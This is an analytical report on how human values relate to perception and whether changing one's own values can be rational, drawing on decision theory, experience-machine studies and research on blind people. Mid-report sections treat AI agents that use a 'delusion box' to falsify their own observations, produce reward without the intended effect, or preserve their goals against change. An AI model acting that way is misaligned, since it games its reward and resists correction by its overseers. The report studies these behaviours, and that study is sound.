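# Whether human values are tied to perception, and whether it can be rational to change one's own values

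## The question and the terms it needs

Value change is a change in what a person wants for its own sake, as when someone who most valued company comes to prefer solitude. It is hard to handle in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, because theorists normally take a person's preferences as given and work out which act best satisfies them. When an act would change those preferences, it is unclear whether the person should choose according to the earlier or the later ones.

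A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, framed the problem as whether it is rational for an agent to modify its own utility function, which is roughly a numerical score for how much the agent wants each outcome. Perhaps the agent should judge the change by its current function. The answer will then usually be no, because a later self with different aims would serve the present aims worse. Theorists of artificial agents call the resulting tendency goal preservation. Or perhaps the agent should do whatever leads to the most utility. A change is then rational exactly when the new function would yield higher expected utility than the old one, given what the agent knows about the world.

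The same participant gave an example for each side. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people, and hardly anyone thinks he would be making a mistake. Yet people often think that someone unhappy should change their psychology and goals to be happier, which looks like advising them to take much the same kind of pill.

An earlier post on the forum, erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), compares Gandhi with Charlie, a depressed man who is certain that life is meaningless and will not improve. Charlie would refuse a permanent cure without side effects, because it would make him believe that everything is fine, which he now thinks is false. Each man refuses to become someone whose outlook he now rejects, and erratio asked why people still feel that the cases differ. A commenter pointed out that Charlie may have other values besides not being deluded.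 If he cares about a family that his depression harms, his present values may already favour the pill, without any appeal to the second standard. The hard cases are those in which everything the person now cares about counts against the change, but the later self would be glad of it.

### Preference and value change

A preference ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent, concerns value rather than fact, and always compares items rather than simply judging one good. Accounts differ on whether a preference is a mental state. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), take a preference to be a mental state that causes choices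 under the right conditions. Their main reason is that talk of preferences could not explain behaviour if it merely redescribed it, and people do seem to explain something when they say that a friend plays David Bowie's records because she prefers them. The LessWrong question also needs the mental sense, because a person's choices can change when their options or information change, without any change in their values.

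Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones. Suppose someone must choose between two lottery tickets and does not care which. If they learn that the left-hand ticket will win, they will prefer it. This new preference derives from their existing preference for winning and their new belief. A fundamental preference is one that no other preference, combined with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies. If pressed to defend it, the person can only say that they like one thing more than the other. People differ in which preferences are fundamental. Two believers may behave identically for years even though one wants to do good and obeys God because God commands the good, while the other wants to obey God and does good because God commands it.

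Value change is then a change in at least one fundamental preference, including the gain or loss of one. The definition is easy to misapply because information can cause such a change. In another of their examples, an outgoing person learns by letter that someone they loved has died, and afterwards loses all taste for company. This is a value change because the news caused the loss without showing that parties are a poor means to something the person still wants. Similarly, an unhappy lawyer who stops caring about rank has changed values, whereas one who drops the goal of partnership on discovering that partners are miserable has only revised a plan. Gandhi's pill is an especially pure case, since it would change his preferences without teaching him anything.

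Some economists have doubted that such changes ever happen. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and that apparent changes in taste reflect changed circumstances. In their model, a heroin addict always wants a commodity called euphoria, but past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so the addict takes more heroin. Similarly, clothes go out of style because people always want social distinction and old clothes no longer provide it. Strohmaier and Messerli grant that one can nearly always build a model of this kind. But they reply that heroin is known to interfere with the nervous system that realises preferences, so it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference unchanged. They add that positing hidden commodities can be as ad hoc as positing changes of taste. Their reply seems right for heroin, but Stigler and Becker's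 account of fashion is at least as good as one that appeals to changing tastes. It also gives a reason not to assume that every change in behaviour reflects a change in values.

### Utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Only a consistent set of preferences has a utility function. The preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

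A woman is choosing among three careers. She prefers teaching to painting, and either one to accountancy. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because so far only the order counts. To give meaning to the gaps between the numbers, decision theorists look at her preferences over gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between painting for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of teaching and a 30 per cent chance of accountancy. If teaching gets 1 and accountancy 0, painting must get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This step assumes that her ranking of gambles meets further consistency conditions. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as they do for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every number by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 12 and 5, and the gamble still has the same value as painting, since 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12.

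This arbitrariness is a problem for the second standard in the LessWrong question, which counts a change as rational if the new function would yield more utility. Suppose the woman will end up in accountancy whatever she does, and she could adopt new preferences that reverse her ranking, with accountancy at 1, painting at 0.7 and teaching at 0. Her utility appears to rise from 0 to 1. But subtracting 5 from every number in the new function leaves the new preferences unchanged, and her utility then appears to fall from 0 to −4. The two sets of preferences give no reason to favor either comparison. Saying that she would do better after the change requires a measure independent of both functions.

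Utility in the modern sense is a number that describes a person's preferences. It doesn't measure happiness, though happiness is the obvious candidate and the example of the unhappy person implicitly relies on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing modern utility with the older hedonistic notion, on which utility was an amount of pleasure and people preferred whatever gave them more. In the modern theory preferences come first, so Gandhi may give a high number to a world without murder that he will never live to enjoy.

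### Why a human utility function is an idealisation

Real people do not meet the conditions. Their preferences are incomplete. Sometimes this is harmless, as when a diner knows which dish she wants but has never ranked the rest of the menu. She may be able to fill that gap by thinking it over. Other gaps may have several equally good ways to fill them, or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. That person may have no ranking of the two, not even a hidden one.

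Transitivity fails too. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one step, which adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, yet at the top he would gladly give back all $10 million to return to zero. Whether such a preference cycle is irrational is contested, but it can lose a person money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. She can trade A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. No utility function represents her preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

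People are also inconsistent over time. On Monday, a man would rather get up early on Friday to run than sleep in. On Friday morning he would rather sleep, though he has learned nothing new, and by noon he regrets it. His values could have changed twice in a day, or they could have stayed the same while his will lapsed. We can't decide which by applying the definitions above, because that requires already knowing what he wants for its own sake. This report therefore uses a looser term, "evaluation function", for whatever process in a person ranks outcomes, whether or not it is consistent.

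The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that behaviour alone cannot determine that function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly has evidence only about what the two components produce together. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

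Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and pick the higher. She may value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and, perversely, always pick the lower. Or she may value neither and have a fixed habit. All three accounts predict that she will always choose tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler accounts does not rule out the perverse one. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. Absurd accounts like the second and third are among the shortest, because building them from the policy takes very little extra code. Any sensible account also has an opposite of about the same length, made by reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language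 and the result assumes a "reasonable" one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, about what people want or how they go wrong, that no amount of observation can supply. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational.

Armstrong's informal version, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a simple agent, H, that presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, after which H presses a second button instead. The switch might have changed what H wants, by changing which button gives it pleasure. It might have worked like coercive brain surgery, forcing H to act against a lasting wish to press the first button. Or it might have freed H from an irksome obligation, so that H could at last press the second. H's program is fully known, and all three descriptions fit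 it. A commenter objected that H has no more values than a retractable pen, which is surely correct. But people do have values, and outsiders dispute in the same terms whether a convert or a patient on medication has changed, been overridden or been set free. Someone who thinks of preferences as mental states can add that a brain may hold evidence that behaviour does not. Armstrong allows for this, but says that using such evidence takes further assumptions.

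### The argument under study

Several people answered the LessWrong question. One objected that if someone wants to change a function, it was never their utility function. Another gave a short, five-step reply that ties the question to perception. This report replaces the reply's term "utility function" with "evaluation function" so that the steps do not assume a consistency people lack.

1. Human evaluation is basically a function of image recognition.
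2. Algorithms capture only a small part of what human image recognition does. The evidence offered is the CAPTCHA, the picture puzzle with which websites tell people from programs.
3. The evaluation function is itself part of the image.
4. Revising the evaluation function is normal for human beings, and is one of that function's own clauses.
5. Revision is therefore rational if rationality means self-alignment, and probably not if it means winning.

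Only the second premise is clear, and it can be tested in ordinary ways. In the first, "image recognition" could mean naming what a picture shows, or it could mean perception in general, including feeling. "A function of" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people's evaluations take what they perceive as input, which is a modest claim, or that valuing something consists in perceiving it in a certain way.

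The third premise is the most obscure of the five. It could mean that people perceive themselves, including their wants, among the things they evaluate. A person could then dislike their own ambition as they might dislike a building, and might choose to revise their values for reasons. The premise could also mean that a person's standards are in the same perceptual machinery that recognises things, and shift as that machinery shifts, in which case revision happens to the person rather than being chosen.

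The difficulty with the fourth premise is the word "clause". A revision clause would be a part of the evaluation function that assigns value to changes in that same function. The fact that people's values change is not evidence of such a clause, since a function can change without assigning any value to change. A clause that assigned positive value to every revision would also assign it to taking Gandhi's pill, so a believable clause has to distinguish among revisions, and the reply does not include such a distinction.

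The last step depends on two terms that the reply doesn't define. Self-alignment presumably means that a person's attitudes and actions fit together and that the person endorses them on reflection. Winning presumably means getting the best results, but someone still has to choose how to measure them. The writer was less neutral between the two than the wording of the step suggests, and added that changing is lifelike and that anything unable to change in this way is alien and dangerous.

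## Valuing experiences and valuing the world

The five-step reply in the LessWrong discussion *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* starts from the premise that human evaluation is basically a function of image recognition. If "image recognition" means perception in general, the premise could mean any of four things. People may acquire their values by perceiving and feeling things. They may value only experiences. Values may be like colours, which depend on how things look to people. Or emotions may be perceptions, so that people detect danger through fear as they detect shape through sight.

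One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A woman who came to love the sea on childhood holidays acquired that value through experience, but she may want the sea to be clean after she dies. Only the claim that people value nothing except experiences would mean that she is confused about what she wants.

### Acquiring values through experience

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards, to explain how experience could produce values. In that theory, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from there onwards. A bus stop has value for a child on the way to the beach, for example, even though it is no fun in itself. Sotala suggests that people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards. In his account, these concepts take on affect, the felt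 pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, and people then value the things the concepts refer to for their own sake.

Feelings spread in roughly the way this account predicts. Someone who has been assaulted may feel fear at the thought of the street where it happened. Someone with a fear of snakes may start by refusing trips to the zoo and end up anxious about any occasion on which a friend might suggest one. A reinforcement-learning program does something similar when it passes the value of one state back to the states that lead to it. Sotala also cites a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games. The way it classified images from *Space Invaders* came to depend on the rewards that followed them, so its internal representation placed screens of similar value close together even when they looked quite different.

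The main objection is that affect and motivation can occur separately. Wanting something and liking it involve distinct processes in the brain, and some interventions suppress one without the other. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but rats deprived of salt start to want them even before discovering that they now like them. So a bodily need can create a want without any new pleasure to learn from. Sotala gives priority to liking, because wants without liking seem closer to compulsions than to values, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. He also concedes that his account would not have predicted the known result that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

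Even if the account is right, it explains where values come from but doesn't settle what they are about. A girl may come to love her brother because playing with him was fun. If he later moves abroad and they lose touch, she can still want him to be happy. Sotala allows for this, because on his account some things keep their value after the original reward stops, while things that mattered only as means lose it.

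### Values as colours and emotions as perceptions

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), the philosopher John McDowell compared values with colours. Nobody can explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look. Yet a tomato stays red in a dark cupboard, because it would look red to a normal observer in daylight. Similarly, a good joke is still funny when the audience is too tired to laugh. Philosophers call such properties response-dependent.

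If murder is bad only because people recoil from it, giving everyone Gandhi's pill would make it good. McDowell avoids this conclusion by limiting the analogy between value and colour. A red object only has to cause a certain experience, whereas a bad act has to merit disapproval, so people who approved of murder after taking the pill would be responding wrongly. But "merit" is already an evaluative word, so someone who doesn't yet know whether Gandhi or his later self would be right about murder can't use the analogy to find out.

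Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that emotions are perceptions of value. To fear a dog is to perceive it as fearsome. One reason to think so is that emotions, like perceptions, can persist when they conflict with a person's beliefs. A visitor standing on a glass floor at the top of a tower may be terrified while believing it is safe, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after she has measured them.

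Critics such as Michael Brady reply that emotions, unlike perceptions, need reasons. If a man is angry with a colleague, it makes sense to ask him why, and if the colleague has done nothing, he ought to calm down. Nobody asks him to justify seeing a car as red. A defender could say that the reasons support only his judgement that the colleague wronged him, but people criticise the anger even when he no longer believes there was any offence.

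Sotala describes a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that gives some support to each side. Participants read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and tell no one. Most condemned the act at once, then gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of birth defects. The immediate verdict resembles a perception, but the search for reasons does not, since nobody feels a need to justify seeing red. Emotions may well alert people to things that matter without being perceptions in the full sense.

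McDowell's and Tappolet's views are both compatible with people valuing things they will never experience. The tomato is red even when nobody is looking at it, and the dog itself is fearsome, whether or not the person notices it.

### Utility over percepts and utility over worlds

The claim that people value nothing except experiences can be put more exactly in terms of utility. Let *e* stand for everything an agent perceives. If its values are percept-based, its utility function gives a number *u*(*e*) to each possible course of experience, and nothing else counts. If its values are world-based, the function gives a number *u*(*w*) to each possible state of the world, *w*. The agent cannot see which state is the actual one, so it multiplies each number by the probability of that state given what it has perceived, and adds up the results:

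Σ *P*(*w* | *e*) × *u*(*w*), summed over all *w*.

Suppose a father must choose between two options for his sick daughter. Under the first, doctors treat her and she has a 90 per cent chance of recovering, but he will hear that she is still ill whatever happens. Under the second, she gets no treatment and has a 10 per cent chance of recovering, but he will receive a convincing report that she is well. Either way, he will never see her again and will forget having made the choice. If hearing she is well scores 1 on his percept-based function and hearing she is ill scores 0, the treatment scores 0 and the report scores 1. On a world-based function that gives 1 to her being well and 0 to her being ill, the treatment scores 0.9 and the report 0.1.

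Once the father has heard the good report and forgotten how he got it, he might put the probability that his daughter is well at 95 per cent, and the formula would then give 0.95. If he chose whatever would make this later estimate highest, he would pick the false report, even though his utility function is about his daughter. To reject the false report, he has to use the probabilities he has now, when he knows that the report will be worthless.

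Peter de Blanc used the same distinction in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a LessWrong post against percept-based utility. He was responding to the argument that the outside world can influence a person's decisions only through the state of their mind, so the person can only choose between anticipated experiences. De Blanc replied that the calculation happens in the person's present mind but can be about any feature of the futures they predict, including how many people are alive in them. A commenter objected that an agent has only sense data to go on, so every utility function it can compute is a function of percepts. This is mathematically correct, since the sum above depends on *e*, but it doesn't help the father decide whether a report he knows to be false should count in favour of an option.

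People who think that only experience matters can explain many apparent counterexamples. For example, another commenter suggested that someone who dies to save others may be avoiding a lifetime of guilt. But guilt wouldn't explain why you would refuse to kill someone for $100 if a drug would then make you forget it and you could never find out. If only your own experiences mattered to you, you should accept, as long as you could enjoy the money. The thought of accepting might be unpleasant, but a larger payment should easily outweigh that brief discomfort. One participant expected that many acquaintances would agree for $100,000. Even that would not prove that their values were percept-based, because they could care about the victim but care about the money more. Anyone who would refuse at any price, however, seems to care about something outside their own experience.

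### The experience machine

The best-known test of the claim concerns only a person's own good. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In a later version, they plug in for life and forget having done so. Nozick assumed that most people would refuse. Philosophers long treated the thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

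Most people do refuse. Dan Weijers put the 1974 version to 79 students, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in. Some refused for reasons that the story excludes, such as fear that the machine would break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of those who refused gave such reasons. Excluding them still leaves about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances.

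Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply reluctant to leave the life they knew, a tendency called status quo bias. In a 2010 study he reversed the scenario, asking participants to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine and to choose whether to stay or unplug. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay. When they would be a millionaire in Monaco, 50 per cent did. The encyclopedia's figure of 13 per cent choosing reality in the reversed scenario applies only to the prison version. With just 24 students in each group, the Monaco figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction.

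Reversing the scenario doesn't remove status quo bias, as Weijers pointed out, because the machine is now the status quo. If the bias explained everything, about as many people would stay in the machine as stay out of it, which was 84 per cent. Only half stayed in when the alternative was life as a millionaire in Monaco. The comparison is rough, since that life has attractions besides being real, but it suggests that the bias is only part of the explanation. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion and notes that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life meet other real people there, and contact with real people is much of what they would lose in Nozick's machine.

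Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 participants, 54.5 per cent thought the machine would be the better choice for Boris. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the machine also offers Boris far more pleasure. People might value reality and still think that enough extra pleasure outweighs it. Suppose the machine offers 10 units of pleasure and real life offers 6, and being real is worth another 3. The machine is then the better choice, with a total of 10 against 9. If both offered 6 units, real life would be better, with 9 against 6.

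Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three of them, or 90 per cent, chose the real life for him. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The encyclopedia calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. People who saw no difference should have chosen each life about equally often, and only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference. That seems a good answer. The encyclopedia's better objection is that choosing the real life gives up no pleasure, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters has a reason to choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show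 how much.

Two other studies suggest that the weight varies from person to person and depends on what is at stake. Hindriks and Douven found that 29 per cent of participants would enter an experience machine but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave similar pleasure. The pill is more familiar, but it also leaves people's perception of the world intact. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino asked participants to choose for other people whose beliefs differed from the truth. For 42 per cent, the other person's welfare did not depend on what that person believed. Another 29 per cent cared about both beliefs and reality, and 22 per cent cared about beliefs alone.

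These results bear more directly on the first premise than on hedonism. A hedonist can say that most people are mistaken about what is good for them, since a common preference for reality doesn't prove that reality is valuable. But the premise is about how people evaluate things, and most of them evidently don't care only about experience. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that even the wish to stay in reality arises from a desire for pleasure, because pleasure shapes all our desires. If so, the wish is like the example of the girl and her brother, because it is still a wish for reality even if pleasure produced it.

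### Agents that could deceive themselves

Theorists of artificial agents have studied a mathematical version of the machine, which they call a delusion box. Ring and Orseau's version lets an agent alter its own observations before it receives them. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is simply the reward it observes, will use the box once it assigns a high enough probability, *P*, to the box existing. Suppose its average expected reward is 0.6 without the box and the maximum of 1 with it. Trying to use the box then has an expected reward of at least *P*. Doing without it has an expected reward of at most 0.6*P* + (1 − *P*), which allows for a perfect reward if there is no box. Trying to use the box is therefore better when *P* is above about 0.71.

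Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, got the idea for a solution from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but he believed that they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. Their happiness mattered to him, so he wanted to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of it. Watching a film didn't count, because it affected only his model of a make-believe world. He proposed building agents that work in two steps. An agent first infers a model of its environment, *q*, from its history of actions and observations, *h*. It then calculates its utility from what the model implies about *z*, the hidden states of the environment:

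*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*), summed over all *z*.

In his first example, an agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the value of a hidden on-off variable and 0 when it guesses wrong. It can overwrite its own observations, but that would make its guesses worse. If it is 99 per cent sure of the hidden value, its guess has an expected utility of 0.99. If it blinds itself until either value seems equally likely, this falls to 0.5, so it does not use the delusion box. This reasoning requires *h* to include the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the agent could not take into account that some of its actions prevent it from seeing.

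Hibbard shows this for simple examples but does not prove it for agents in general. His method also requires a designer to describe what the agent should care about in terms that will match something in the model it later learns. The agent values observation only for its usefulness, so in a perfectly predictable environment it would have no reason to keep observing once it had learned an accurate model.

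People seem to differ from Hibbard's agent here. Suppose the father can no longer do anything for his daughter and has to choose between hearing the truth about her and a comforting lie. Her chances are the same either way, so a utility function that is only about her health gives him no reason to prefer the truth. If he prefers it anyway, he also values not being deceived. Many people who refuse the experience machine may have this value too, since refusing it on Boris's behalf does nothing for anyone else.

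### Valuing what one can only infer

In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued more generally that human values are mostly about latent variables, the things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than directly observes. People care about trees, cars and other people, for example, which they infer from the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about differences they may be unable to see, such as whether a smiling person is happy.

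People can therefore value things they will never find out about. If a man went missing ten years ago, his old friend may hope that he is living happily somewhere and never learn whether he is. Wentworth's account also covers people who are too remote for the friend to think of. An agent can act on a utility function without working out every part of it, because it only needs to know how its options would change the total.

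Such values are hard to learn by watching what someone does or by asking for their reactions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone. Wentworth adds that even if a person were perfectly rational, their behaviour would not show how much they valued the happiness of people they could not affect. Asking for reactions can also mislead. An AI system might show someone pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. They may rate a world badly if it includes news photographs of mass graves, and rate another world well because its genocide went unreported. The system might then conclude that they want genocides to stay out of the news.

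Wentworth's title refers to the further difficulty of working out what in the world, if anything, a latent variable corresponds to. Someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate that wish. A tree is an easier case because it belongs to a pattern that other observers could also find. Other concepts fall between these two cases because they fit the world only roughly, and they may include many of the concepts people care about most.

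### When a better model arrives

If a person's values depend on the concepts in their model of the world, those values can lose their clear meaning when the model improves. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental, it can no longer tell from its original goal which states are good.

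He suggests translating each state in the new model into the states of the old one that it most resembles, and then applying the old utility function. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. A program searched for the translation that would best let each model reproduce the other's predictions. It matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the second new position to the second old one, and the fourth new position to the third old one. The new middle position became roughly half the second old position and half the third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as one would expect.

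If the agent instead assigned the four old positions utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the same translation would give the five new ones 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The middle value is a compromise that was not among the agent's original values. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for a limited class of models and is too slow for large ones.

People face similar problems. Sotala describes an old principle of American law that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, this would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. People again had to decide what an old concept was for, and applying it strictly would have protected something that few landowners had cared about. The case is not quite an ontological crisis,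 since the world had changed more than anyone's theory of it.

Such cases blur the line between changing one's values and changing one's beliefs. If only one translation makes sense, as with the right-hand end of the corridor, the agent has learned something and kept its values. If several are equally good, the agent can't use what it has learned to choose between them. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that honouring the dead was what had always mattered, or might stop caring about them. It is hard to say which response would preserve the original value in a new form.

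Percept-based values largely avoid the problem. An agent that wants only a certain signal can revise its model of physics repeatedly, because the signals it can receive stay the same. De Blanc rejects this solution for artificial agents because people build them to change the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes. The agent might produce the signal without the changes, as a father who preferred the false report might. The protection is also incomplete, because de Blanc's method assumes that the agent's senses never change, and he leaves open what should happen when they do.

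### What remains of the first premise

The premise is false of most people as a claim about what they value, though it may be roughly true of the minority who think that welfare depends only on what someone believes. It is plausible as a claim about how people come to have values, but too strong if "basically" is meant literally, since bodily needs and reasoning also play a part. Philosophers still take seriously the comparison of values with colours and the view that emotions are perceptions, but neither implies that what people value is their own experience.

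Wentworth's account suggests a better way to understand the premise. A woman has to recognise her brother to care about him, and she has to read his face or his letters to know whether he is happy. Recognition lets her identify, from what reaches her senses, the people and things that her values are about. Her evaluations depend on perception in this modest sense, and damage to her ability to recognise things could cut her off from what she values without changing her values.

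## What human cases show about perceiving and valuing

Psychologists and neurologists have studied people who lack a sense, people who have gained one, and people whose perceptions do not bring the usual feelings. These cases test two ideas about how perceiving relates to valuing. The first is that human evaluation is literally image recognition, which would mean that people blind from birth should value very different things from people who can see. The second is that perceiving something is enough for valuing it, in which case anyone who can follow a melody perfectly well should also get something from it.

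### Judging bodies by touch

Physical attractiveness seems like something people need sight to judge. Men in Western countries tend to prefer women whose waists measure about 70 per cent of their hips, and one explanation is that they learn this preference from pictures in the media. Karremans, Frankenhuis and Arons, in *Blind men prefer a low waist-to-hip ratio*, tested this explanation with two identically dressed female mannequins, whose waist-to-hip ratios were 0.70 and 0.84. Nineteen men blind from birth felt both mannequins and rated each from 1 to 10. Nineteen sighted men rated them by looking, and another nineteen rated them by touch while blindfolded.

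All three groups preferred the narrower waist on average. The approximate ratings were 7 for the narrower waist and 6.25 for the wider one among the blind men, 8 and 6.5 among the men who looked, and 7.5 and 7 among the blindfolded men (Dolan, 2010, *Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio*).

Karremans and colleagues concluded that men can develop the preference without ever having seen a woman, but that sight may strengthen it. Their data support the first conclusion much better than the second. The preference did not differ significantly in size between the groups, and it was smallest in the blindfolded men, who had seen women all their lives. If sight did strengthen the preference, it may have done so only by making the two mannequins easier to compare.

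The origin of the blind men's preference is unclear. It may be partly innate, or they may find a body more attractive when it is more typical of its sex. They may also have heard from friends and relatives what sighted men admire. In that case the preference would still depend on other people's vision.

Blindness seems to affect how much men care about looks. In *The Role of Vision in the Emergence of Mate Preferences*, Scheller, Matorres and colleagues (2021) asked 38 blind and 56 sighted adults to rate the importance of 33 characteristics in a partner. Physical attractiveness mattered less to blind men than to sighted men, but just as much to blind women as to sighted women. Blindness made no difference to how much either sex cared about status or personality, but blind people cared more than sighted people about a pleasant voice.

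Concern for other people's opinions may partly explain the surprising result for women. Fifteen of the 19 blind women, but only 8 of the 19 blind men, believed that their partner's appearance affected how other people saw them, and people who believed this gave more importance to looks. So a blind woman may want a handsome husband partly because her sighted friends will see him, in which case her preference derives partly from caring how they see her. The study is a weaker test of the effects of lifelong blindness than the one with mannequins, since only 53 per cent of the blind participants had lost their sight by the age of six months, and one had lost it at 60.

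### What blind people know about appearance

A person's values depend on the concepts in their model of the world, so it also matters how much blind people know about things they can't see. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow without understanding what the word meant. Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University has found that blind people understand more than Locke supposed, though their understanding has gaps.

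Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but at only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If blind people learned about appearance by memorising descriptions, one would expect the groups to agree most on colour, because it is the easiest of the three to describe. The word "white" covers what polar bears, swans and sheep have in common, whereas sighted participants struggled to put their groupings by shape into words.

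Blind people seem instead to work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, while most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This method sometimes gives the better answer. More than half of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, compared with a fifth of the sighted participants. The scales are too fine to see easily.

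*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study in which the group found a similar pattern for colour. Only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all of the 19 sighted participants did. But both blind and sighted participants expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two books. They made the same kind of distinction for invented objects from an imaginary island.

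Blind people can also use an object's purpose to judge how colourful it is. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how many colours things such as a fairy tale book or an instruction manual would have. On average, blind participants' answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Answers from a version of the language model GPT-4 trained only on text correlated at about 0.5 with people's, so language alone evidently contains much of this information.

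Knowing that children like colourful books is different from liking them oneself, and these studies tested only the knowledge. They show that blind people can form preferences about many visible things, such as wanting a child's book to be bright, but not what those preferences are like for them. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* comes closer to testing feeling. It reports that colour-blind people associate colours with much the same emotions as other people do. But someone can report that red goes with anger because everybody says so, and feel nothing in particular when looking at red.

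### Hearing music without enjoying it

About 5 per cent of healthy adults get little or no pleasure from music, although they enjoy other things, according to Belfi et al. (2017). Researchers call this specific musical anhedonia. *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero et al., 2014) compared ten people with the condition, ten who enjoyed music an average amount and ten who enjoyed it unusually strongly. Those with the condition perceived music normally, but they gave pleasant music low ratings and their bodies did not show the usual signs of excitement. They responded as other people do to a chance to win money, so their general capacity for pleasure was intact.

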